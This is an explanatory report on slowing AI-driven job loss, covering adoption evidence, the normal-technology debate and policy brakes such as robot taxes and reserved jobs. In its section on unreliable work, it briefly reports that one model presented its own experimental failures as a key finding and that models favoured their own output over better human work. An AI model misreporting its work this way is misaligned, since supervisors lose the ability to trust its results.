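# Can AI job loss be slowed without stopping AI? The evidence, the policies and a 20-year transition

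## What it would mean to slow job loss without stopping AI

Job displacement by artificial intelligence (AI) includes both jobs that people lose because AI now does them and jobs that employers would once have filled but no longer offer. Governments, unions and some AI companies have begun to ask whether a country could spread this displacement over more years, so that people have time to retrain, move or retire, while AI keeps improving and more workplaces use it.

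Nearly ten years ago, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates suggested a "robot tax" that would slow automation for a while and help pay for retraining. Politicians mostly did not take it up. According to *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Brookings, AI's effect on work barely figured on the American policy agenda until 2026, when public anxiety and an election year produced a rush of proposals. In the polls Brookings averages, about three-quarters of adults fear that AI will lead to job losses.

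### Development, adoption and displacement

AI development means building more capable AI systems. Adoption means that firms and public bodies use AI in their work. Displacement, the loss of jobs to AI, may follow adoption. A government could try to slow any of the three. It could cap the computing power that companies use to train new models (development), refuse to license driverless taxis (adoption), or tax firms that replace staff with software (displacement).

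Brookings bases its framework on the gap between AI adoption and worker displacement. Its "brakes" are measures that slow the replacement of workers even as firms adopt more AI. The framework also includes "steers", which nudge employers and workers toward less vulnerable kinds of work; "buffers", such as unemployment insurance; and "shifts", which would change the role of paid work, for instance through a shorter week or a public stake in AI wealth.

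Some policies that slow displacement also limit adoption. One of Brookings' examples of a brake is a 2025 Illinois law that bars AI from replacing community college teachers. The law protects teachers by forbidding one use of AI, so it also limits adoption, though narrowly. Human-in-the-loop rules, which require a person to make or approve a decision that AI could make alone, limit adoption in much the same way. A no-layoff agreement, by contrast, leaves the firm free to use as much AI as it likes.

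A firm that adopts AI has room to choose how quickly it cuts jobs. Suppose an insurance firm employs 100 claims handlers, ten of whom retire or quit in a normal year. It buys an AI system that reads claim forms, fills in records and drafts letters, so 70 handlers can now do the work of 100.

The firm could keep all 100 staff and put the spare hours into fraud checks and phone calls that it used to skimp on. It could shrink to 70 over three years through attrition, which means not replacing people who leave. Or it could lay off 30 people in the first month. In all three cases, the firm adopts the same AI system on the same date. Attrition and layoffs also leave it with the same number of staff, but layoffs take jobs from 30 people at once, while attrition spreads the loss over three years among 30 people who won't know they would have been hired.

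But attrition shrinks a workforce only as fast as people leave. Suppose a better model arrives and the firm needs only 40 of its 100 handlers. At ten departures a year, reaching 40 takes six years, and the firm pays surplus staff in the meantime. A rival that dismisses people immediately can undercut it. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the worry that lean "AI-first" companies will take business from older ones across whole industries, and that this pressure will speed up job cuts. A promise by one employer is therefore weaker than a rule that also binds its competitors.

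### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A task is one part of a job. A radiologist, for example, reads scans, talks to patients, confers with other doctors and manages staff. AI usually takes over tasks before it takes over whole jobs, so researchers often start by measuring exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up.

The best-known figures come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. They counted a task as directly exposed if a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), or software built on one, would at least halve the time it takes. They found that around 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and roughly 19% could have half or more affected. These figures estimate exposure and are not forecasts of job loss, though readers often take them that way.

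Imas and colleagues explain in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* why exposure is a poor guide to displacement. If AI takes over one of a job's twenty tasks, the firm still needs a person for the other nineteen, but if it takes over a job's only task, the job is gone. Employers therefore have more reason to automate the last human task in a job, because a $10 million system that does so saves the whole wage, while the same money spent on one task in twenty leaves every worker on the payroll. A long-haul truck driver, whose job is mostly driving, may be in more danger than a management consultant with a much higher exposure score. The consultant may even gain, because time saved on slides and data goes into tasks that AI cannot yet do. One reader of the essay replied that a job with many tasks may look safe, and even increasingly valuable, until AI can do nearly all of them,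 and then disappear very quickly.

Demand matters as much as the make-up of the job. Imas and colleagues imagine a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. New technology lets each of them make ten, and the price falls. If customers still want ten calculators a day, nine workers lose their jobs, but if they want more than a hundred, the firm hires. The price elasticity of demand measures how much more of something people buy when its price falls. When it is above one, purchases grow by a larger proportion than the price drops, and cheaper work can mean more jobs.

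*Beyond Job Displacement*, by Autor and Thompson, compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, both of whom did rule-bound work that computers took over during the past forty years. Employment of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their wages rose by 39%. Employment of inventory clerks rose by 175% while their wages fell by 13%. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks the software removed. Accounting software took over the simple filing and arithmetic, leaving harder work that fewer people could do. Almost anyone could do the inventory clerk's job once scanners and stock systems had taken over the difficult part. The growth of online shopping presumably also raised the number of inventory clerks, but the comparison is still a reason not to predict job numbers from a list of automated tasks, and it shows that workers can keep their jobs and lose pay.

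### What counts as a lost job

Gross job loss is the number of jobs that disappear. Net job loss is that number minus the new jobs that appear. In Tawil's example of a supermarket checkout, four self-service kiosks replace four cashiers and one employee watches over the kiosks, so the gross loss is four jobs and the net loss is three. Over long periods, net figures can look harmless, since 60% of American jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

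The net figure does not show who bears the losses. Autor and Thompson point out that new kinds of work usually go to different people from those whose skills have lost their value; factory workers replaced by machines rarely became programmers. A country with no net job loss can therefore still have many people in trouble. How many depends on its adjustment capacity, the number of displaced workers it can retrain and re-employ in a year. When gross job losses exceed that number, some people wait longer for work and others stop looking and leave the labour force, often through early retirement or disability benefit. This is the main reason to care about the speed of job loss as well as its eventual size.

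Layoffs are the visible part of job loss. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, counted more than 100,000 in the first half of 2026 that companies attributed to AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That count could be too high or too low. Some employers may blame AI for cuts caused by earlier over-hiring, which critics call "AI washing", and others may cut jobs because of AI without saying so.

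Missing hires are even harder to see. When the invented insurer shrinks by attrition, there are no dismissal notices or news reports of layoffs, but 30 vacancies never open. This affects young people first because they are the ones looking for entry-level jobs. In 2026 surveys that Brookings cites, 55% of business leaders and 68% of investors expected less entry-level hiring. A policy that only forbids layoffs would not help these applicants, and might hurt them if firms protect existing staff by hiring nobody new.

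### The S-curve

New technologies tend to spread slowly, then fast, then slowly again. At the start, few firms try them because the tools are awkward and hardly anyone knows how to use them. Each firm that succeeds makes the next attempt easier, because suppliers improve the product, workers learn the skills and competitors copy what they see. Near the end, only reluctant firms and difficult cases remain. A chart of the share of users over time looks like a stretched letter S. The rows below show this curve for a hypothetical technology that takes forty years to spread.

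```
Share of firms using the technology

Year  0    2%  #
Year  5    5%  ##
Year 10   12%  ######
Year 15   27%  #############
Year 20   50%  #########################
Year 25   73%  ####################################
Year 30   88%  ############################################
Year 35   95%  ###############################################
Year 40   98%  #################################################
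```

Even in a forty-year transition, nearly half of the adoption happens between year 15 and year 25. If displacement follows adoption at all closely, most of the hardship comes in that decade. At year 10, only about one firm in eight uses the technology. An observer would see the same figure whether adoption was about to speed up or stall, so low early figures are little help in predicting what comes next.

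The choice of forty years has a precedent in electrification. Tawil notes that factories took more than forty years to make the most of electricity, because owners had to redesign the factory floor around it. Brookings judges that AI is already spreading much faster than electric power did. It adds that the ordinary difficulty of changing an organisation has been the main limit on disruption so far. Regulation, union bargaining, the cost of AI tools and any worker-friendly design in them have done little to limit it.

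### What AI can do at work in December 2026

AI now handles many office tasks well but still fails at most whole assignments. OpenAI's page on its September model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records, and researching and drafting summaries among the model's abilities. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems real freelance projects, from floor plans to advertising videos, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system passed on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the index appeared less than a year before, though the test did not include the newest models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI on the regular work of their own research group, Epoch AI. In October the two leading models met 65% of the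 requirements on average and did better at coding and data analysis than at work that calls for judgement, but every task would have been sent back for revision or thrown out. In November, with stronger models available, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. Epoch has, however, dropped basic chart-making from its test because a model usually gets it right the first time, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work.

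### Four answers

Tawil's paper sorts the participants in the wider debate about AI and jobs into three camps. It attributes their disagreement to different views on how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and spread through the economy, and on how many new jobs will appear.

| Camp | When AI does many work tasks reliably | How strongly new jobs appear |
|---|---|---|
| The alarmed, such as Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | Within 5 to 10 years | Weakly |
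| The patient, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | After more than 10 years | Moderately |
| The excited, such as the investor Marc Andreessen | Views vary | Strongly |

People who agree on these forecasts can still disagree about what to do. There are four main positions on slowing job loss.

One is that adoption is slow by itself. Anyone who sides with the patient camp on the first question has little reason to slow it further, because unreliable systems, old software and the work of reorganising a firm already hold it back. Tawil reports that this camp prefers to wait and see, while collecting better data and perhaps repairing parts of the safety net.

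Another answer is to slow displacement on purpose. Its supporters doubt that friction will delay it for long enough. Some also point to externalities, which are costs that a firm's decision imposes on others. An employer that lays off half a town's office workers, for example, saves their wages while the town bears the consequences. An automation tax, which is a tax on replacing workers with machines or software, would make the firm take that cost into account. This answer also depends on a middling view on the second question, because extra time is worth most if there will be other jobs to move into, or at least if older workers can reach retirement before their work goes.

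People who expect AI to create many new jobs tend to say that governments should let adoption proceed and support the workers it displaces. They object to delay because it holds back the cheaper services and new businesses that would create those jobs. The support they propose includes retraining and wage insurance, a temporary payment that covers part of the gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. David Autor, whom Tawil places among the more cautious of the excited, thinks large-scale job creation is possible but far from certain, and that it depends on how society chooses to use AI.

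The last answer is that only limits on AI itself would work. This follows from taking the alarmed position on both questions to its conclusion, though it isn't a separate camp on Tawil's map. If AI will soon do nearly everything that people do for pay, including any new kinds of work, then a rule that keeps a person working alongside AI becomes more expensive every year and protects a job with less and less to do. On this view, slowing displacement delays job loss by a few years but doesn't make it any easier to deal with when it comes.

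Different camps may also be right at different times. Tawil describes a future where friction slows adoption for some time, as the patient expect, until a research breakthrough removes the main obstacles and suddenly proves the alarmed or the excited right. A government that had waited for job losses to show up in the statistics would then be writing policies to slow them while adoption was already rising fast.

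## The view that adoption will take decades by itself

The best-known case for leaving adoption to its own slow pace is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations change slowly however fast the technology improves. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor.

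*AI as Normal Technology* splits progress into stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, and adoption begins when people and firms decide to use them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a laboratory breakthrough is little help in predicting when an accountant's office will work differently. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, said in a published conversation with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly that the pace of adoption depends on how quickly human behaviour can change. Narayanan's slides on the paper for the World Bank end with advice to "promote diffusion", which is close to the opposite of slowing adoption.

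Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They grant that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal. Their examples are bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

### Unreliable work

A firm can hand a task to AI only if the result is good enough to use or easy enough to check. Kapoor and his co-authors see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out research and write it up, expert reviewers rejected the papers. The gap also helps explain why benchmark scores make AI look readier for work than it is. According to *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the normal-technology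 essay, the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble real professional work.

The best recent support for this argument comes from Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, and it set their text allowance so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A supervisor would have to understand the experiment quite well to catch this mistake, so meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't save 65% of the labour.

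AI did better in the November round but still fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

The best average rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, if the two rounds are comparable. Hong and colleagues expect staff to hand over each task once AI meets the full standard for it. Until then, a person has to check and repair the work, so AI may improve for a long time with little effect on a workplace before the last few percentage points make a large difference. Unreliability slows adoption today, but that can change quickly.

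### Reorganising the firm

A company that gets a better AI model still has to decide which records the AI may open, who checks its work and what the staff will do instead. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this process with the electrification of factories, which Citrix's *To understand AI's future impact, check out this playbook* (2025) dates to about 1880 to 1930.

A typical factory in 1880 had one steam engine, which turned a long overhead shaft. Belts ran from the shaft to the machines, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors put a large motor in the engine's place and kept the shafts and belts, so the work stayed the same. Others gave each group of machines a motor, and eventually owners fitted one to every machine, an arrangement called unit drive. *AI's three stage revolution*, a blog post by curious-abhinav on the historical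 research, explains that owners could then lay out the factory to follow the flow of materials. Without the overhead shafts, factories also became lighter, airier and safer.

Newport's *On the Dynamo and Email* draws on a study by the economist Paul David to show that factories took decades to arrive at unit drive, which now looks like the obvious design. In David's figures, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and only slightly more than half in the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power stations opened.

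The comparison is good evidence that the benefits of a technology can come many years after it is bought, but it is weaker as a forecast for AI. Factory owners had money tied up in buildings and steam engines that still worked, while an office can reach a new AI model through computers it already has. New companies also have no old routines to rebuild, which is why Tawil's "AI-first" firms could put pressure on established ones. Even electrification sped up partway through, and most of the shift in factory power took place in a little over twenty years.

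### Liability

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly in fields such as medicine, law and transport, where mistakes can do serious harm and someone is held responsible for them. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a maker of hospital record software. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospital use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from cases that doctors had already spotted.

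After a failure like this, hospitals have good reason to demand long trials and keep a doctor in charge. The doctor is also responsible when something goes wrong, and a hospital that removed the doctor would have to take on more of that responsibility itself.

But liability protects some workers much better than others. A bad advertising slogan rarely leads to a lawsuit, and a clerk's error is often easy to correct. The protection may also weaken as AI improves, because a firm might have to justify not using a system that makes fewer serious errors than people do.

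This mechanism depends partly on policy. Legislatures and courts decide who is liable, and professional bodies decide who may practise. Kapoor and colleagues include regulation, professional norms and political pushback among the bottlenecks. Part of the "natural" slowness of adoption therefore comes from rules that people chose. Some of these rules already slow job loss, and a government could speed it up by relaxing them.

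### Tasks that stay slow

Suppose a software team spends 30 hours writing code and 70 hours reviewing, testing and releasing it. If AI cuts the writing to three hours, the project still takes 73 hours, and even instant code would only bring that down to 70. As AI speeds up one step, the other steps make up more of the total time.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied this effect across three generations of AI coding tools. The first completes code as a programmer types, the second works alongside the programmer, and the third works alone until a task is finished. The study covers 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026, according to Huxiu's *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), an account in the Chinese business press. Coding activity rose by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*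 (2026).

| Tools in use | Rise in coding activity | Rise in software releases |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 40% | 10% |
| Adding agents that work alongside a programmer | 140% | 20% |
| Adding agents that work alone | 180% | 30% |

Lines of code grew far more, by 741% with the second generation of tools. This mainly shows how poorly lines of code measure output.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces early in the process and the human work that comes later. This number measures how easily one can stand in for the other. At zero they would have to be used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and at high values either could largely replace the other. An economist's standard formula shows what 0.25 implies. Set both inputs to 1 at the start and, purely for illustration, give them equal weight:

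```
output = (0.5 × code^-3  +  0.5 × human work^-3)^(-1/3)
```

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If code rises by 180%, to 2.8, and human work stays at 1, output rises by about 24%. If code rises without limit, output rises by only 26%, so the 180% increase already provides nearly all the possible gain. Raising output further requires more human work or AI that can also do the later steps.

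Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found one of those slow steps, code review, in separate data from 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Coding became more productive, but software output and employment did not change to match. So review is a bottleneck partly because some of the code is worse, as well as because there is more of it.

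Programmers took up AI early and can install a new tool in an afternoon, so the fact that bottlenecks hold back even software is strong evidence that adoption is slow. It is less reassuring about jobs. According to Huxiu's account, new apps multiplied after the middle of 2025, but people spent no more time in total on newly released apps. Either the extra apps were poor or customers struggled to find them. If people don't want much more software when it becomes cheaper to make (low price elasticity of demand), companies may eventually want fewer programmers, and the bottlenecks would only delay that.

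### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT, made a similarly modest forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the American economy. Firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work, and AI would cut the cost of those tasks by roughly 14%. Multiplying these last two figures gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade, which is too small to notice in most years.

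The result depends heavily on the inputs. The 23% comes from research on the cost of automating visual tasks, and the savings estimate comes from experiments with early AI assistants. If firms could instead profitably automate half of the exposed work and save 30% on it, the same calculation would give 3%. The half and the 30% are invented, but neither seems far-fetched after two years of better models.

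Productivity also doesn't measure job loss. A company that replaces a $50,000 employee with a $48,000 system destroys a job and adds almost nothing to productivity. Acemoglu expects slow economic gains, but he has warned about this kind of "so-so" automation for years and wants governments to steer technology towards helping workers rather than leave it to the market.

### Signs of faster adoption

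*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) uses national surveys to compare the spread of chatbots and similar tools with that of earlier technologies. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, nearly 40% of working-age American adults had used these tools. Personal computers had reached only about 20% after three years. At work, generative AI had spread at least as fast as the personal computer.

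Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most people used the tools only occasionally, so the same survey implied that AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. They also note that a personal computer was expensive, while anyone could try a chatbot for free. Both points are fair, and they show that estimates of adoption depend heavily on what one counts. Firms report lower use than individuals do. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of businesses that had recently used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. Many workers evidently started using AI before their employers had reorganised work around it, which is consistent with both the normal-technology argument and the beginning of a steep S-curve.

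OpenAI's figures on its own staff are harder to reconcile with this view. In October its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of those checks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reached a similar overall conclusion about public models and added that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

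OpenAI is a very unusual employer. Its researchers understand the tools, have strong reasons to use them and can spend far more on them than an ordinary office would. Even so, the company cautioned in the September instalment of *Research acceleration* that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress behind these measures, and said that people still set priorities and judge results. We can't use the figures to predict when an insurance office will change, but they weaken any forecast that relies on AI staying as unreliable as it was in the spring.

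### What a distant forecast would mean

Whether a forecast with a distant date supports a slow transition depends largely on the milestone being forecast. Suppose experts expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, but only around 2050. A single occupation that AI was slow to master would be enough to delay that milestone. Long before then, AI could do most of the work in dozens of other occupations, and an employer may not need a system better than nine out of ten professionals to decide that it needs fewer of them. The milestone also covers only what AI can do, so firms would need further time to adopt it. Such a forecast would therefore be compatible with either large job losses in the 2030s or hardly any.

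### If AI becomes reliable

Proponents say this view doesn't depend on AI being weak. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that readers may have misunderstood their thesis if they came to accept it because they were disappointed with GPT-5, then OpenAI's new model. In 2026 Kapoor and colleagues still expected capabilities to improve quickly. The original essay describes a future with far more advanced AI, in which people spend more and more of their working time controlling AI systems. On this account, reliable AI would change the work people do, but people would still be needed.

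That answer works better for some of the mechanisms than for others. Liability and the habits of large organisations could slow adoption for many years after AI becomes reliable. But as AI's work improves, people need to check it less. Fewer tasks stay slow too, because AI could learn to do the slow ones well, including reviewing code. Controlling AI may not take many people either. One employee watches over four checkout kiosks, and the argument doesn't rule out one employee watching over more.

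*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this worry further. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains, but it is unclear where they would move if machines replaced brain power too. The post interprets Narayanan as saying that AI might gradually come to substitute for people in much of their work over the next few decades. If that reading is right, the disagreement with the alarmed camp is largely about timing. Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology* by oliviahelens, argues that a gradual start would not make AI normal.

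Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the median outcome, without putting probabilities on the alternatives. A government could accept it and still want a plan for a faster transition. It also needs to look beyond the national average to individual places and occupations. Telephone exchanges replaced their operators over decades across the United States, but in any one city the change could come almost overnight. In radiology, by contrast, jobs have grown while AI improved. Narayanan and Kapoor aimed their essay mainly at drastic measures against superintelligence. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell judges that their argument doesn't extend to laws on the harms of present and near-future AI, which the reviewer says include labour displacement.

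## The view that the replacement of workers should be slowed on purpose

Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, thinks government and business would have to retrain people or spread the change over time if AI moved too fast for society. In a January 2026 interview at Davos, transcribed by the World Economic Forum, he compared AI with electricity and the internet but added, "It is not going to roll out over 20 years." He guessed that his bank would have fewer employees in five years even though it is still growing.

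Dimon's example was trucking. The United States has about two million commercial trucks, and he thinks driverless ones would save lives and cut emissions. He would still "phase it in", because if the switch happened all at once, drivers who earn $150,000 might have to take jobs that pay $25,000, and he expects that to cause civil unrest. Most American truck drivers earn far less than $150,000, so the typical fall in pay would be smaller, but a sudden switch would still leave two million people looking for work at the same time.

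When an interviewer asked JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon whether he wanted the government to stop the bank from laying off large numbers of people, he said "we would agree" if that was necessary "to save society". The headline of Fore's *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people* (2026) is stronger than his answer. When pressed, Dimon said he preferred local incentives for companies to retrain staff and slow the cuts. He also said of the technology itself, "you're not gonna slow it down". A month later he told investors that he was not predicting a crisis, only urging people to plan for one, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Jamie Dimon says society should start preparing for AI job displacement* (2026). By then AI had displaced some of the bank's staff, and the bank had offered them other jobs.

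### Bill Gates on buying time

Gates argued for a robot tax in Delaney's *Bill Gates* (2017), an interview for the news site Quartz. A factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income tax and social security tax, so Gates thought the government should collect a similar amount when a robot does the same work. The money could pay people to look after the elderly, teach smaller classes and help children with special needs.

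Delaney asked whether a robot tax would discourage innovation. Gates was willing to "slow down the speed of that adoption somewhat", because robots might become good enough for warehouse work, driving and cleaning at about the same time. He argued that governments could use the delay to find out which communities were suffering most and which transition programmes worked. He preferred a tax to a ban.

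In August 2026, Gates renewed the proposal in his essay *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026) and extended it to AI tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies count to measure use and bill for it. "A tax would slow the rush away from human labor a little," he wrote, as quoted in Pringle's *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (2026). He also proposed "Human Reserved" jobs, which society would keep for people even if machines could do them.

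In the interview behind Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates suggested that people should always do some of these jobs, such as childcare and jury service. Other protections would be temporary, for people who can't realistically start again, such as factory workers late in their careers. AI might also enter some occupations gradually, over years or decades. In "a very extreme form" of the idea, Gates could imagine reserving up to 40% of jobs at first.

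In 2017, Gates expected displaced workers to move into care and teaching, but he now thinks AI will outperform people at so many kinds of work that retraining won't be enough. That would make a temporary delay less useful. It could still let a 58-year-old driver keep working until retirement, but a 25-year-old needs an occupation that will last. This may be why Gates now wants to reserve some jobs for people permanently.

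### The Brookings framework

Neither Dimon nor Gates proposes to stop companies from building better AI. Brookings proposes brakes to gain time "without necessarily discouraging AI adoption". Time alone does not give anyone a new job or an income, so Brookings combines the brakes with steers, buffers and shifts.

| Kind of policy | An example Brookings gives |
|---|---|
| Brakes | Require employers to assess the effects of automation before they change core jobs |
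| Steers | Recruit millions of people into nursing and the building trades |
| Buffers | Give workers a right to retraining |
| Shifts | Guarantee people an income or a job |

Policies to slow automation and policies to steer it can overlap. Brookings classifies New York bills that would tax companies for replacing workers as steering, while Gates wants his tax partly to slow automation. A tax could do both, by delaying some automation and making employers look for uses of AI that keep workers.

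Brookings also gives a reason not to leave the pace of replacement to bargaining between workers and employers. Just under 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and the jobs most exposed to AI tend to have the fewest union members. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI after a long strike in 2023, but few office workers could do the same.

### The argument in four premises

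The case for a brake rests on four claims about the world, all of which evidence could support or weaken.

| Premise | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| AI may displace workers faster than suitable new jobs appear | What employment data show so far; the sections on radiology and customer service |
| Firms do not pay the full cost of layoffs | Whether fast job loss does more harm than slow job loss; Taxes and subsidies that would slow or redirect automation |
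| Extra time lets people retire, retrain or choose other careers | Insurance and retraining for workers who lose their jobs; What a 20-year transition might look like |
| Sudden job loss endangers political stability | Whether fast job loss does more harm than slow job loss |

Even if all four are true, how much economic benefit to give up to avoid the harm is a value judgment that data can inform but not settle.

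Economists disagree about whether new jobs will keep up with those lost to AI. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Daron Acemoglu, whose productivity forecast was modest, told Guggenheim (*AI & Tech Brief*, 2026) that AI will probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade.

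Spread evenly, that would be 1% of jobs a year, which a healthy economy could probably absorb. If displacement followed the S-curve instead, nearly half of it would come in the middle two and a half years, at almost 2% a year, and some occupations and towns would lose far more than the average. Anil Gupta, a business professor at the University of Maryland, sees no disruption in hiring data so far and prefers a four-day week if displacement grows (UMD-Smith, *Smith's Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates' AI Job-Loss Warnings*, 2026). Supporters of a brake can answer that a serious risk of fast job loss is enough to justify one, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. But the more harm a brake would do, the more likely fast job loss has to be to justify it.

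Firms that lay off workers leave some of the costs to others, including the strain on public budgets. Taxes on wages fund the safety net, so revenue would fall just as more people needed help. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni wrote in GeekWire that he agrees with Gates on this point, though he rejects most of Gates's remedies.

Gates adds that the American tax system favours machines, because employers pay payroll tax on wages but can usually deduct the full cost of a robot immediately. Firms deduct wages too, so the advantage comes mainly from payroll tax. The employer's share on a $50,000 salary is about $3,800, so a firm could save money by replacing that worker with a system that costs $52,000.

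A slower transition helps people close to retirement, and it lets students avoid a shrinking occupation. For people in mid-career, the value of the delay depends on what happens during it. Dimon called Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers who lose jobs to foreign trade, "incredibly poorly done". Brookings points out that training does not by itself create good jobs. If a government protected truck drivers for ten years but gave them no better help than that programme did, many of them would face the same problem when they were ten years older.

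**Political stability.** Dimon's warning of unrest is hard to test, because no country has yet lost jobs to AI on the scale he describes. The nearest American precedent is the decline of manufacturing, which had its strongest economic and political effects in the regions that depended most on heavy industry. The share of American adults who think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, according to Pew Research figures that Pringle reports. In 2017 Gates worried that people who feared innovation would not shape it in positive ways. Someone who wants AI to succeed could therefore support modestly slowing the replacement of workers to prevent a harsher public reaction later.

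### "We Must Act Now"

The most prominent recent statement on AI and jobs might seem to endorse this view. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released it on 13 July 2026, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, announced it in *We Must Act Now* (2026). In four sentences, the signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They see a risk of large-scale job displacement and a chance of major gains in living standards.

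They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these effects and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI toward complementing people. They do not ask anyone to slow AI, its adoption or job losses. They also propose no specific laws, as Wilson (2026) notes in *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*.

The organisers counted more than 200 initial signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates, but Reuters' *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026) reported 15 laureates. Two days after publication the total was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). HR Brew's *Get a move on!* gave more than 21,000 in the same week, which looks like a misprint. The signatories range from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen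 on the right, and include senior people at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia to lead economic research at Anthropic, according to Buie-Moltz's *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

Axios attributes this breadth to tight, vague wording, and the signatories probably disagree about whether to slow job loss on purpose. Korinek commented that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI may give them only a few years. That could be a reason to slow job loss or, equally, to prepare faster, which is what he recommends. Acemoglu wants to redirect AI because he regards the pursuit of artificial general intelligence as "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans". Redirecting AI might slow job loss as a side effect, but it would also change which AI systems companies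 build, whereas a policy that only slows job loss would not.

### Lost benefits

Critics of a deliberate slowdown fear that it would delay the gains from AI along with the job losses. When Gates first proposed the robot tax, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers called it "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans of New York University argued that the tax would reduce investment and growth, and could lower hiring and wage growth wherever robots help workers rather than replace them. John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, objected similarly even to the milder language of "We Must Act Now". He was glad that policymakers had not steered the development of the steam engine, and thought they had destroyed nuclear power by steering it.

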